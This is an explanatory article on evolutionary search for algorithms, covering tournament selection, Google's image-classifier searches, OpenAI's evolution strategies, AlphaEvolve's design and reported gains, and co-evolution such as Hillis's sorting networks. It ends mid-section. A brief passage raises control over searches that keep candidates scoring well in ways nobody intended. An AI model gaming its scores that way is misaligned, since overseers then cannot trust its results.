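# Competition between algorithms and the prospect of machines out-designing people

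## What it means for algorithms to compete

An evolutionary algorithm is a search procedure that maintains a population of candidate solutions, alters and scores them, and keeps some for the next round. A candidate can be almost anything a computer can store and test, such as a circuit layout, a data centre schedule or a short program. Computer scientists took the idea from biology. Since the 1980s, some have applied it to neural networks, which are webs of simple computing units whose connections change as the network learns from examples. This branch of the field is called neuroevolution.

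People who say that algorithms "compete" usually mean some version of this procedure, but the word covers two rather different arrangements that are easy to confuse.

### One round by hand

The procedure needs variation, inheritance and selection. The computer copies existing candidates and alters the copies, often at random, so that they differ from one another. Each altered copy keeps most of what worked in its parent. The computer then uses scores to select which candidates stay in the population and which ones to copy. A candidate's score is its fitness, and the program or test that computes it is the evaluator.

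Suppose that four programs classify photographs as cats or dogs, and the evaluator runs each program on the same 1,000 photographs. In this invented example, A gets 71% right, B 64%, C 80% and D 58%. The computer draws two programs at random, B and C, and deletes B because it has the lower score. It then copies C, makes a small change to the copy, and tests the new program, E, which gets 78%. In the next round, the computer draws A and E, deletes A, and makes an altered copy of E, called F, which gets 83%.

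| Program | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71% | 71% | deleted |
| B | 64% | deleted | |
| C | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| D | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| E (altered copy of C) | | 78% | 78% |
| F (altered copy of E) | | | 83% |
| Average | 68.25% | 71.75% | 74.75% |

E scored below its parent, but the best program at the end descends from it. D, the worst program, is still there because the computer never drew it, which had a one in four chance of happening over two rounds. C was safe from the start because the highest scorer wins every comparison it enters.

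Researchers call this scheme tournament selection, and Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) used it with a population of 1,000 in a Google experiment described in *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*. They also give a rough argument for keeping more than two candidates. Suppose any single change to C makes it worse, and only two changes in a row make it better. In a population of two, C always competes against its own altered copy and wins, so the computer discards the copy before a second change can build on it. In a larger population, an altered copy such as E may survive long enough to produce F.

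The changes the computer is allowed to make also determine the search space, which is the set of candidates the search could produce. If the computer can only adjust numbers inside a program, no number of rounds will give the program a new structure. Real and colleagues say that the experimenter contributes "mostly through the choice of mutations", and their comparison shows how much that choice can exclude. They list nine hand-designed networks and mark three of them as inside their search space. The most accurate of the nine was outside it, so more computing time alone would never have led the search to that network.

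### What the search can change

At the lowest level, the search changes a network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects the next. Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence* describes the classic method, which starts with random weights, makes many slightly different copies, keeps the best ones, and repeats. In the simplest version, people design the network's structure beforehand and the search changes only the weights. OpenAI's 2017 experiment worked at this level.

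Google's experiment of the same year varied the networks' structure and training settings. The permitted changes included inserting or removing a layer, adding a connection that skips layers, and altering the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction at each training step. Ordinary training still found the weights, and a child network kept its parent's weights wherever their structures matched.

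In code evolution, the candidates are pieces of source code, and a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots, which writes both prose and programs) proposes changes to them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system of that name. The system takes a parent program from its database, adds some earlier programs as inspiration, asks the language model for an edit, runs the edited program, and stores it in the database with its scores. The language model is useful because most random edits to source code break the program. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), who evolved small low-level programs in this way in *Digital Red Queen*, point out that a practical search therefore needs some prior knowledge of where the working programs lie.

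A search could also change the learning rule, the procedure by which a network corrects its weights after an error. A better rule would improve every network that later used it, which is why this possibility attracts so much speculation. Novikov and colleagues illustrate the format of an edit with one in which the language model replaces Adam, a standard training rule, with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights a little at each step. The example doesn't report a discovery, because researchers had already published both rules.

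Claims about machine design differ in how much the machine designed. A search that tunes the numbers in a network that people designed has done far less of the design than a search that writes the algorithm, even if both reach a record score.

### A fixed test, or rivals

In the cats-and-dogs example, C scores 80% whatever else is in the population, even if we delete B or add a hundred better programs. *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates* (2014) calls this kind of fitness "objective", meaning that it belongs to a point in the search space and any two candidates at that point have the same fitness. The fitness of candidate $x$ is then $f(x)$.

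In the other arrangement, fitness also depends on the rivals that $x$ meets, and is written $f(x; R)$, where $R is the set of those rivals. When the rivals are evolving too, this is competitive co-evolution. Core War, the 1984 game that Kumar and colleagues used in *Digital Red Queen*, is a clear example. Programs share a simulated memory and try to crash one another, and the last one running wins. *Digital Red Queen* spreads $N$ points evenly over the time steps of a battle between $N$ programs, and the programs still running at each step split that step's points equally.

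If two programs battle and one crashes exactly halfway through, the survivor finishes with 1.5 points and the loser with 0.5. They split one point evenly during the first half, and the survivor takes the whole of the other point during the second. If the survivor then faces a stronger program and crashes at the halfway mark itself, its score drops to 0.5, even though its code has not changed.

In tournament selection, the computer draws candidates in pairs and removes the one with the worse score. The candidates don't compete directly, because each is scored separately on the same test, which doesn't change over time. Quartz, explaining the Google and OpenAI experiments to general readers, compared the algorithms to horses. The comparison fits well as long as each horse runs alone against the clock, so that its speed round the track is a single number, however complicated its causes.

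Programs can also fight each other while the test they face stays fixed. In the first experiment by Kumar and colleagues, each candidate fought a program that a person had written. This opponent fought back but never changed during the run, so selection worked as it would with any fixed test. The test began to change only in their later experiments, when each round's winner joined the opponents for the next round.

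Most algorithms publicly described as competing for "survival of the fittest" are selected on a fixed test. Google's image classifiers were selected this way, as are the algorithms in most published uses of AlphaEvolve. Kumar and colleagues write that most work on evolution with language models also treats the problem as static optimisation. One well-known exception is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II. Quanta Magazine reported that DeepMind developed it by evolving a population of players that competed against each other.

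Algorithms are sometimes made to compete because there is no fixed test to give them. *Coevolutionary Principles*, a handbook chapter, describes co-evolution as an approach to problems for which nobody has a function that could score a solution. It is hard to write down what makes a good StarCraft player, but fairly easy to see who won. Competition also makes the test harder as the rivals improve, so nobody has to write a new one.

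When algorithms compete against opponents that are also changing, there is no fixed standard for measuring their progress. On a fixed test, a rise from 71% to 83% is clearly progress on that test. But a program that scores 1.5 in round fifty of a co-evolving contest may be much better than one that scored 1.5 in round five, or no better, because the two scores come from different opponents. According to *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a study of simulated predator and prey robots, the central difficulty of the method is that agents can improve against their current opponents while getting worse against others. The populations can even cycle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

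### Fittest by whose measure

In biology "fittest" refers to success in leaving descendants, but in an evolutionary algorithm it means scoring highest on the chosen measure, which can be odd. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, whose work Quanta Magazine describes, evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze. When they selected the robots that ended up closest to the exit, the search favoured robots that ran into dead ends that pointed towards it, and produced a robot that got out in 3 of 40 runs. When they ignored the exit and counted as fittest the robots whose behaviour differed most from that of the others, the search produced a robot that got out in 39 of 40.

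At present, a person nearly always chooses the measure. Novikov and colleagues sum this up in a diagram with the words "Human defines 'What?'". The user writes a function that takes a candidate and returns one or more scores. If the problem is to find the largest graph (a set of points joined by lines) with some property, the function runs the evolved code, checks that the graph it builds has the property, and returns the graph's size. The commercial version divides the work the same way. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* tells customers to bring working code and the metrics by which they want it improved.

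Language models are starting to supplement or replace scores that people define. AlphaEvolve can add marks from a language model for qualities that are hard to define in code, such as a program's simplicity. *Evolution & Foundation* (2026) goes further by using Gemini, Google's language model, to pick the winners in Mutator, a system that evolves visual forms. An artist or a cost function had previously done this. Gemini compared 16 forms in pairs and picked eight winners, which made up the next generation along with one altered copy of each. The comparisons were in pairs because early trials had shown that Gemini was much more reliable at comparing two forms side by side than at judging all 16 at once. People chose Gemini as the judge, but nobody had to define a score. The forms do nothing to one another, so this is closer to a fixed test than to co-evolution, but the standard is now the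 model's judgment, which no one has written down.

A high score also needs to be compared with a baseline, the existing or simpler method that a new algorithm must beat. The choice of baseline can make the same result look large or small. In the fixed-opponent experiment of Kumar and colleagues, a program that the language model wrote in a single attempt beat 1.7% of the human-written programs on average. Best-of-eight sampling, in which the model writes several programs and the experimenters keep the best, produced a set of programs that together beat 22.1%, and evolution produced a set that together beat 89.1%. The gap is big, but evolution had 1,000 iterations against each opponent, and a stricter baseline would have given plain sampling as many tries.

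The same experiment shows why generalisation, meaning performance on tasks or opponents that played no part in the selection, needs a separate check. As a group, the evolved programs matched or beat 96.3% of the 294 human-written ones, but a single evolved program matched or beat only 27.9% on average. Each was strong against the opponent used to select it and much weaker against the rest.

Jeff Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber's AI laboratory, argued in 2019 that researchers should put more effort into AI that designs AI, with algorithms producing both the networks and the environments in which they learn. He also told Quanta Magazine that it is "completely hubristic to think that we will know the outcome of these processes". If he is even partly right, it matters whether machine search will overtake human design, and in which parts of the work. It also matters how much people still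 contribute, counting the evaluator, the starting program and the permitted changes, and who stays in control of a process that keeps whatever scores well, including candidates that score well in ways nobody intended.

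## How Google and OpenAI have used selection against a fixed score

Within about a month of each other in 2017, Google and OpenAI published experiments that put neuroevolution back in the news. Google later built several more such systems and has offered one, AlphaEvolve, to all its cloud customers since July 2026. The work before AlphaEvolve is now history, but it is still worth describing, partly because the researchers ran controls that show which part of the procedure produced the results, and partly because a press account got one of the methods wrong.

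### Google's image classifiers (2017)

The cats-and-dogs example is a small-scale version of the experiment by Real and colleagues, in which 1,000 networks had to sort small colour photographs into ten classes of common objects. The networks trained on 45,000 pictures, and the researchers measured each network's fitness on another 5,000. They calculated the published accuracies on a final 10,000, which they had not used for training or selection.

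Every network started as a single layer without convolutions, the pattern-detecting operations that good image classifiers of the time depended on. Real and colleagues intended these first networks to perform very badly, because a poor start keeps the experimenter from rigging the search. Then 250 computers ran tournament selection on the networks in parallel for a few days, training each altered copy before it joined the population.

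The researchers ran the whole experiment five times. The best network got 94.6% of the test pictures right, and the average over the five runs was 94.1%. The same procedure, with no adjustment, reached 77.0% on a harder collection with 100 classes, though they ran that only once.

Without selection, when the computers deleted and copied networks at random, the best accuracy reached in the same time on the same hardware was 87.3%. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of selection, because random copying produced mostly small networks that trained quickly. The control run performed about $2 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations, 450 times fewer than the average of $9 \times 10^{19}$ for an evolved run. In a second control, the children did not inherit their parents' weights and had to learn from scratch. Accuracy fell to 92.2%, so part of the success came from ordinary training that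 accumulated over the generations.

The best hand-built networks were still ahead. The search beat ResNet, a well-known human design from the year before that had scored 93.4%, but newer human designs had reached 96.0%, 96.2% and 96.7%. The search failed to find the 96.0% network even though it lay inside the search space, so the size of that space was not the only limitation.

The population in each run got stuck, at a lower accuracy in some runs than in others. Esteban Real, the lead researcher, told Quartz the difficulty was like the evolution of wings, where half a wing may not help an animal much, although a full one lets it fly. His team could free a stuck population by raising the rate of random changes for a while or by wiping all the networks' weights, but both methods took a lot of computing time. The team also tried three ways of combining two parents in one child, but none improved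 the results.

### Removing the oldest instead of the worst (2018)

In the cats-and-dogs example, tournament selection protected program C for as long as nothing outscored it. Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) removed this protection in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. Their population held 100 networks. At each step the computer drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate of them, made a random change to the copy, trained it and added it to the population. It then removed the oldest network, however good it was. If programs A to D had joined in alphabetical order, C would have been removed in the third round despite scoring 80%.

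A removed network can no longer be a parent, but the computer keeps a record of every network it has trained and returns the most accurate one at the end. Real and colleagues explain that the usual rule makes the search focus on good networks too early, and that removing the oldest makes it explore more.

At each step of the experiment, the computer samples 25 networks with replacement from a population of 100, so the best network has a chance of $1 - 0.99^{25}$, or about 22%, of being in the sample and becoming the parent. Under the age rule, a network is eligible for exactly 100 samples, so one that stays the best throughout would have about 22 children on average. Under the usual rule, the best network stays until a better one arrives. If none did, it would be the parent of about 4,400 of the 20,000 networks in a full run.

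Luck also affects the scores, because two training runs of the same design rarely give exactly the same accuracy. Suppose a design that normally reaches 90% once scores 92% by chance. If the computer removes the worst candidates, that lucky network can remain for a very long time. If it removes the oldest, the design survives only through its descendants, which the computer trains anew. Most of those will score nearer 90%, so a design has to do well repeatedly to last.

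One run took 450 graphics processors about seven days. The researchers compared evolution with random search and with reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives. Here the system was a second network that proposed designs, and the reward was a design's accuracy. They gave all three methods the same code for building, training and testing networks, and ran each five times. Evolution led early on, but reinforcement learning caught up by the end. Both beat random search, and the evolved networks needed less computation to run than those from reinforcement learning.

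The researchers enlarged the best evolved design, named AmoebaNet-A, and reached 83.9% accuracy on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They presented it as the first evolved classifier to surpass hand designs. By then, however, the record it had to beat was held by designs produced by reinforcement learning rather than by people.

Researchers also did much of the design work for the 2018 search. They made every candidate a stack of repeated modules in a fixed outer plan and set the number and width of the modules by hand, so the search designed only the inside of two kinds of module. It beat human designers, whereas the 2017 search, which was almost unrestricted, lost to them. Real and colleagues report that limited lifetimes can give better results than the ordinary removal rule, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the removal rule with the whole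 gain.

### OpenAI's evolution strategies (2017)

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks to play Atari video games and to control simulated robots. People fixed the structure of each network, and the method searched only for its weights. It keeps a single list of weights, $\theta$, and repeats three steps:

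1. Draw $n$ lists of random numbers, $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$, each as long as $\theta$. The numbers come from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of one.
2. Make $n$ altered copies of the network, where copy $i$ has the weights $\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_i$, and let each play one game or take one walk. Its total score is $F_i$.
3. Move $\theta$ according to

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

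Here $\sigma$ sets how much the copies differ from the current weights, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far $\theta$ moves after each round of scores.

Take a network with only two weights, so that $\theta = (0.50, 0.20)$, and let $\sigma = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.01$ and $n = 2$. The first random list is $\varepsilon_1 = (1, -2)$, which gives a copy with weights $(0.60, 0.00)$, and this copy scores 3. The second is the mirror image, $\varepsilon_2 = (-1, 2)$. It gives a copy with weights $(0.40, 0.40)$, which scores 2. The sum in the formula is

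$$3 \times (1, -2) + 2 \times (-1, 2) = (1, -2)$$

and the factor in front is $0.01 / (2 \times 0.1) = 0.05$. So $\theta$ moves by $(0.05, -0.10)$ to $(0.55, 0.10)$.

The new network's weights lie between those of the old network and the better copy, so neither copy had them. The worse copy also helped determine them, because a low score in one direction is evidence for moving in the opposite direction. If both copies had scored 3, the two terms would have cancelled and $\theta$ would not have changed.

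Quartz reported that OpenAI copied its best-scoring "worker" algorithms, mutated the copies and killed the bad ones, as in Google's experiment. That accurately describes tournament selection, but not OpenAI's method, which discards all the altered copies after every round, including the winners, and moves one set of weights by a score-weighted sum of the random changes. The confusion may have begun with how Salimans and colleagues introduce the wider family of evolution strategies, in which the highest scorers recombine to form the next population. They then say that their own version represents the population by a probability distribution and shifts its centre. Strictly, the method therefore falls outside the definition of an evolutionary algorithm as a search that keeps some candidates for the next round.

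It is closer to ordinary training, which works out mathematically how each weight affects the error and moves all the weights downhill. That calculation needs a smooth relation between weights and score, and in a video game there may be none, since a tiny change in a weight can flip a decision and end the game. Salimans and colleagues therefore maximise the average score of the copies scattered around $\theta$. Averaging blurs out the jumps, and the slope of the blurred score is

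$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over all possible random lists $\varepsilon$. The sum in step 3, divided by $n\sigma$, is an estimate of that slope from $n$ samples.

To make the estimate steadier, the researchers always tested random changes in mirrored pairs, as in the example, and weighted them by the ranks of their scores instead of the scores themselves. The better copy gets the same weight whether it scores 3 or 3,000, so one freak result can't move $\theta$ far.

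The method's practical attraction was speed. If each computer has the others' random seeds (the starting values for generating random numbers), it can reconstruct the changes they tried, so the computers need to exchange only scores. Quartz considered it the method's main limitation that each computer reports a single number, but Salimans and colleagues saw this as the great advantage, because more than a thousand computers could work together while sending each other almost no data. A simulated humanoid learned to walk in under ten minutes using 1,440 computers.

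On Atari games, an hour of training with evolution strategies used about as much computation as a published day-long run of A3C, a reinforcement learning method. It did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28. Evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much game data to match A3C's final performance on most games. For some games, random changes to the weights tended to produce networks that pressed the same button whatever was on the screen, until the researchers changed how the networks processed their inputs.

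Salimans and colleagues argue that evolution strategies have an advantage on long tasks. The standard reinforcement learning methods they use for comparison try random actions at every step, so the noise in their estimates grows with the number of steps. Evolution strategies add randomness only once, to the weights, so the noise doesn't grow with the length of the task. Large models are a concern because, in theory, the number of rounds needed for a general problem of this kind grows in proportion to the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues respond that the difficulty of the task matters more than the number of weights. They point out that duplicating a model's inputs doubles its weights without making it harder to fit.

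### Evolving the settings, then the learning algorithm (2017–2020)

Besides its weights and structure, a network has training settings, or hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which people usually choose before training begins. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), from DeepMind, describes a method that evolves these settings during training. Many networks train side by side, each with its own settings, drawn at random from a range that people chose. The method periodically compares each network's score with the others'. If a network is doing badly, the method replaces its weights and settings with those of a better one, then either changes the copied settings slightly at random or draws new ones from the original range, and training continues.

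Children inherit learned weights along with the design, as in Google's experiment of that year. The whole search therefore takes about as long as training one network, if there are enough computers to train the population in parallel. The winning line of networks ends up with a learning-rate schedule produced by the search, instead of the single rate or fixed schedule a person would normally choose.

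That timetable can be a poor one, as *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) explains. The selection is greedy, so it favours whatever scores best at the moment of comparison. Lowering the learning rate tends to bring a quick gain as a network settles, so networks that lower it early win the comparisons and spread. Good hand-tuned timetables often keep the rate high for much of the training, which gives worse scores in the meantime. In those cases the evolved network finishes below the hand-tuned one. The populations of 2017 became trapped for the same reason, since candidates were selected only on their present score, without regard to later gains.

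AutoML-Zero, a Google project of 2020, searched for the learning algorithm itself. The computer started with empty programs, altered them at random, and from time to time selected those that did best on a set of learning tasks. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) reports that the search found useful programs even though they are very sparse in such a large space. In the first experiments, "teacher" networks with random weights supplied the right answers for the tasks. The search found neural networks that learn by gradient descent, the method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error that nearly all modern training uses.

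In later experiments the researchers allowed more kinds of operation and set the task of telling apart two classes of real pictures. They also tried starting from an existing algorithm, which the search then adapted to the circumstances. When a task made it easy to memorise the training examples without learning anything general, the search produced operations resembling dropout, a known remedy that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When a task required fast learning, the search produced a learning rate that falls over time.

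All of these were rediscoveries, since people had published gradient descent, dropout and falling learning rates long before. But the search started from empty programs and made random edits that used no knowledge of the literature. The rediscoveries are therefore evidence that selection can find good learning rules, though much weaker evidence that it will find better ones than people have.

### Language models write the changes

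Code evolution replaces these random edits with edits by a language model, and OpenAI was early to use it. In 2022 Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI used a language model to alter programs that control simulated robots, and Novikov and colleagues list this work among the forerunners of AlphaEvolve. OpenAI is also known for self-play, in which agents train against copies of themselves, but that is a form of co-evolution. The OpenAI papers date from 2017 and 2022, so they don't show whether it selects algorithms against fixed scores today. The recent figures below are all about Google's system.

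Google DeepMind's first system of this type was FunSearch, in 2023. A language model wrote new versions of one short function, a program scored them, and the better versions went into later prompts. Novikov and colleagues describe it as the first demonstration that a language model could help find new and provably correct knowledge on an open scientific problem. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, has the same basic design but far fewer restrictions.

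| | FunSearch (2023) | AlphaEvolve (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What it can change | one function, up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Testing one candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands are enough |
| Size of the language model | small, with no benefit from larger ones | better models give better results |
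| Measures of success | one | several at once |

The comparison comes from Novikov and colleagues, whose team at DeepMind built both systems. The row on model size probably matters most for the future of the method. FunSearch did not improve with a larger language model, but AlphaEvolve does, so better language models now improve the search.

#### One pass through AlphaEvolve

A user first adds special comments to the code to mark the parts that the system may rewrite. The rest stays fixed. The marked code has to run, but it can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number.

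For each new attempt, the system puts the parent and the other programs it has drawn from its archive into a prompt. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the prompt contains an image classifier with an accuracy of 86.2%, an earlier one with 79.6%, and a request for a new idea to improve the code. The prompt may also contain equations, research papers or instructions from the user. The language model may suggest instructions for later prompts, which the system keeps in a separate archive, so the wording of the prompts can evolve too.

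Gemini then answers with a passage to find in the parent program and the text to replace it with, so a small change to a long file needs only a few lines. The 2025 version used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash for many ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro for an occasional better one.

Next, the evaluator runs the edited program. Some evaluations finish in seconds, but the system can use around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. To avoid wasting that much computing on poor candidates, the user can order the tests from easiest to hardest, so that a program reaches the harder tests only after doing well on the easier ones.

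Selection is subtler than it was in 2017. Novikov and colleagues say their archive combines two older ideas, islands and MAP-Elites. Islands are separate sub-populations, which keep one successful family from taking over the whole population at once. MAP-Elites groups candidates by some feature and keeps the best in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and complexity as typical features. A short program with a middling score can survive because it is the best of the short ones, and its ideas stay available for later prompts. The paper also says that only correct programs of the top rank return to the archive.

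Novikov and colleagues tested whether evolution contributed to the results or the language model was capable enough to produce them alone. On two mathematical problems, they gave the model the same starting program every time, so that no attempt could build on an earlier success. The results were clearly worse. They were also worse when the researchers left the background information out of the prompt and, on one of the problems, when they used a single small language model. The test with the fixed starting program supports the claim that selection matters, at least for those two problems, and it resembles the 2017 run with selection switched off.

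For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an answer, rather than evolving the answer directly. Each program received the best answer so far and had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Its score depended on the size of the improvement. Early programs made large gains from a crude start, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments. This work produced an arrangement of 593 spheres that all touch a central sphere in eleven-dimensional space, one more than the previous record. Evolved search code also produced AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

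### What Google reports from its own machines

Google's data centres run a scheduler called Borg, which assigns each incoming job to a machine. A bad assignment strands resources: a machine may run out of memory while many of its processors stand idle. AlphaEvolve started from the scoring rule that Borg was already using and evolved a replacement, which is short enough to print. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. The machine's priority is then

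$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and, other objectives aside, the job goes to the machine with the highest priority.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so $c = m = 0.5$ and its priority is −3. Another has 20 processors free but only 5 gigabytes, so $c = 0.1$, $m = 0.8$ and its priority is about −9. The rule picks the first machine. On the second, the job would have left 18 processors free but only 1 gigabyte of memory. The two fractions at the end of the formula make up most of each priority value, and their sum is smallest when the job takes equal shares of the free processors and memory.

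The evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the rule on recent workloads not used in the search, and Google introduced it in all its data centres. They report that it recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and that measurements after the introduction confirmed the simulator's results. According to their launch announcement, the rule had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. Google preferred it to a solution from deep reinforcement learning because it performed better and engineers could read it. A mistake would also have done limited damage, since the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job.

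Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program tailored to a particular chip, that multiplies large matrices during Gemini's training. The kernel cuts each matrix into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrix and on details of the hardware. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule that picks the size. Google collected matrix shapes from users of the kernel, then used half of them to select a rule and the other half to test it. The evolved rule sped up the kernel by an average of 23% over an existing rule written by human experts, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

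The gap between 23% and 1% implies that this kernel took up roughly a twentieth of the training time. Google's two accounts from May 2025 both say that the experiments took days, but the white paper says they replaced several months of human effort, while the announcement says weeks.

AlphaEvolve rewrote a circuit in Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), to remove unnecessary bits. Google's designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly, and the change went into a forthcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues don't report how much area or power it saved. They do report that software tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the main benefit was finding it earlier. Of the three results, this is the weakest evidence that the search outdid existing methods.

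In a fourth result, AlphaEvolve sped up a version of FlashAttention, a common component of language models, by 32%. It started from code that a compiler had produced and already optimised heavily. Human experts confirmed that the final code was correct for every possible input.

### The 2026 report and the commercial release

Google's May 2026 impact report, by Novikov and colleagues, presents AlphaEvolve as a core part of the company's infrastructure. Engineers regularly use it in designing the next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, describes a circuit from AlphaEvolve as "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon, but the report again gives no measurement. According to the report, AlphaEvolve achieved in two days what had previously taken months of concentrated human work on cache replacement, the choice of which data to discard when fast memory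 is full.

*AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview of the commercial version in December 2025. The commercial version became generally available on 9 July 2026, and *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) says that all Google Cloud customers can use it. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) explains that AlphaEvolve sends altered versions of a customer's program to the customer's own computers, which run and score them. The scores then go to Google's system, which selects among the versions and proposes new ones.

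The table gives a selection of the gains in the two documents.

| Use | Reported gain | Compared with | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less excess writing to storage | not spelled out | Google |
| Compiled software | nearly 9% less storage space | not spelled out | Google |
| Correcting DNA sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | the same model before the changes | Google |
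| Power-grid calculations | workable solutions in over 88% of cases | 14% before | Google |
| Quantum circuits | a tenth of the error | conventionally optimised circuits | Google |
| Warehouse routes, FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | routes already heavily optimised | customer |
| Demand forecasts, Coolblue | over 5% less forecast error | the forecast in use | customer |
| Training a large model, Klarna | twice the speed | its earlier training program | customer |

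Every figure in the table is self-reported, and so are the 0.7%, 23% and 1% figures from 2025. InfoQ (2026) noted that the performance figures in the July announcement came from Google or from customer testimonials on Google's blog, with no independent benchmarks. Nobody outside Google can measure how much capacity Borg strands. The mathematical results are easier to verify because Google published the constructions, so anyone can count the spheres or check the multiplications.

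Self-reported results can still be true, and the scheduling rule is supported by a formula, a test on unseen workloads and a measurement after deployment. That is more evidence than most companies give for their claims. The customer figures have much less support. The accuracy gain reported for the advertising group WPP was 10% in May and 5–10%, depending on the use, in July. AlphaEvolve's part in the compiler saving was also less direct than the figure suggests, since it provided "insights" for the new strategies that saved the space.

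In one of the July testimonials, a laboratory at Old Dominion University in Virginia says that AlphaEvolve rediscovered a known model of how death rates rise with age. The laboratory used it to search for programs that model this rise, and after about 500 evaluations the search arrived at the Kannisto model, which researchers had published in the 1990s. The laboratory says the system had no prior knowledge of that literature. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the edits came from a language model trained on an enormous amount of text, very likely including descriptions of the Kannisto model. AutoML-Zero's edits were random, so its rediscovery of gradient descent couldn't have come from training text. When a language model writes the edits, it is difficult to tell whether the search discovered a result or the model reproduced it from its training, unless the result is new.

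Companies that tried AlphaEvolve and gained nothing have little reason to appear on Google's blog, so readers can't judge from the testimonials how often the method succeeds. Google Cloud's documentation is more useful on that point because it lists problems for which customers should use something else. For linear programming and related problems, where established methods already give exact solutions, Google Cloud advises against AlphaEvolve and expects the older algorithms to do better.

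## How algorithms evolve against each other

AlphaEvolve and its predecessors all needed someone to write the scoring program first. For games, that requirement is close to circular. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, an early paper on evolving players for a simulated game of tag, points out that selecting against a fixed expert requires an expert player before the search for one can begin. If the candidates play one another instead, no expert is needed, but the search can go wrong in ways that a search on a fixed test cannot.

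### Sorting networks and the lists that defeat them

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps that puts a list of numbers in order. Each step compares the numbers at two fixed positions and swaps them if the larger comes first. The aim is to use as few steps as possible. A network that is one step short may still sort most lists, so its fault is easy to miss.

For lists of three numbers, (1,2) is the step that compares the numbers in the first and second positions and swaps them if the first is larger. Network X consists of (1,2) and then (2,3). Network Y has the same two steps in the opposite order, and Z consists of (1,2), (2,3) and (1,2) again. If X gets the list 2, 3, 1, its first step changes nothing and its second swaps the 3 and the 1, which leaves 2, 1, 3.

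| List | X | Y | Z | Networks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | sorts | sorts | sorts | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | sorts | sorts | sorts | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | sorts | sorts | sorts | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | fails | sorts | sorts | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | sorts | fails | sorts | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | fails | fails | sorts | 2 |

Half of these lists are useless for selection, because every network sorts them. Daniel Hillis, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, had the same problem with networks that sort sixteen numbers. When he scored each network by the share of test lists it sorted, evolution quickly produced networks that sorted most of them. After that, most of the tests no longer distinguished between networks, and the population tended to stop improving.

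Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, therefore let the tests evolve too and called them parasites. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* credits the scheme to him and describes a network's fitness as proportional to the number of tests it passes, and a test's fitness as proportional to the number of networks that fail it. The last column of the table is therefore the fitness of each list.

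Selection would copy the list 3, 2, 1 and drop the three easy lists. After a few rounds, the surviving tests might be two copies of 3, 2, 1 and one of 2, 3, 1. Z would pass all three, Y would pass one and X would pass none. Y would then score higher than X, although they tied on the original six lists and neither has changed since.

Hillis reports that the parasites improved the search by keeping it from getting stuck at local maxima, which are solutions that every small change makes worse. If the tests are fixed, a network at a local maximum can stay there indefinitely. If the tests evolve, they concentrate on whatever that network gets wrong, which lowers its fitness and gives other networks a chance to replace it.

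### When one side gets too far ahead

Hillis's rule works only while each side wins some of the time. Suppose the population contains X and Y but not Z, and every surviving test is a copy of 3, 2, 1. Both networks fail every test and score zero. Each sorts four lists out of six and is one step short of a perfect network, but because their scores are equal, selection can't favor either one, so the networks change at random and may well get worse. The same thing happens to the tests if every network passes every test.

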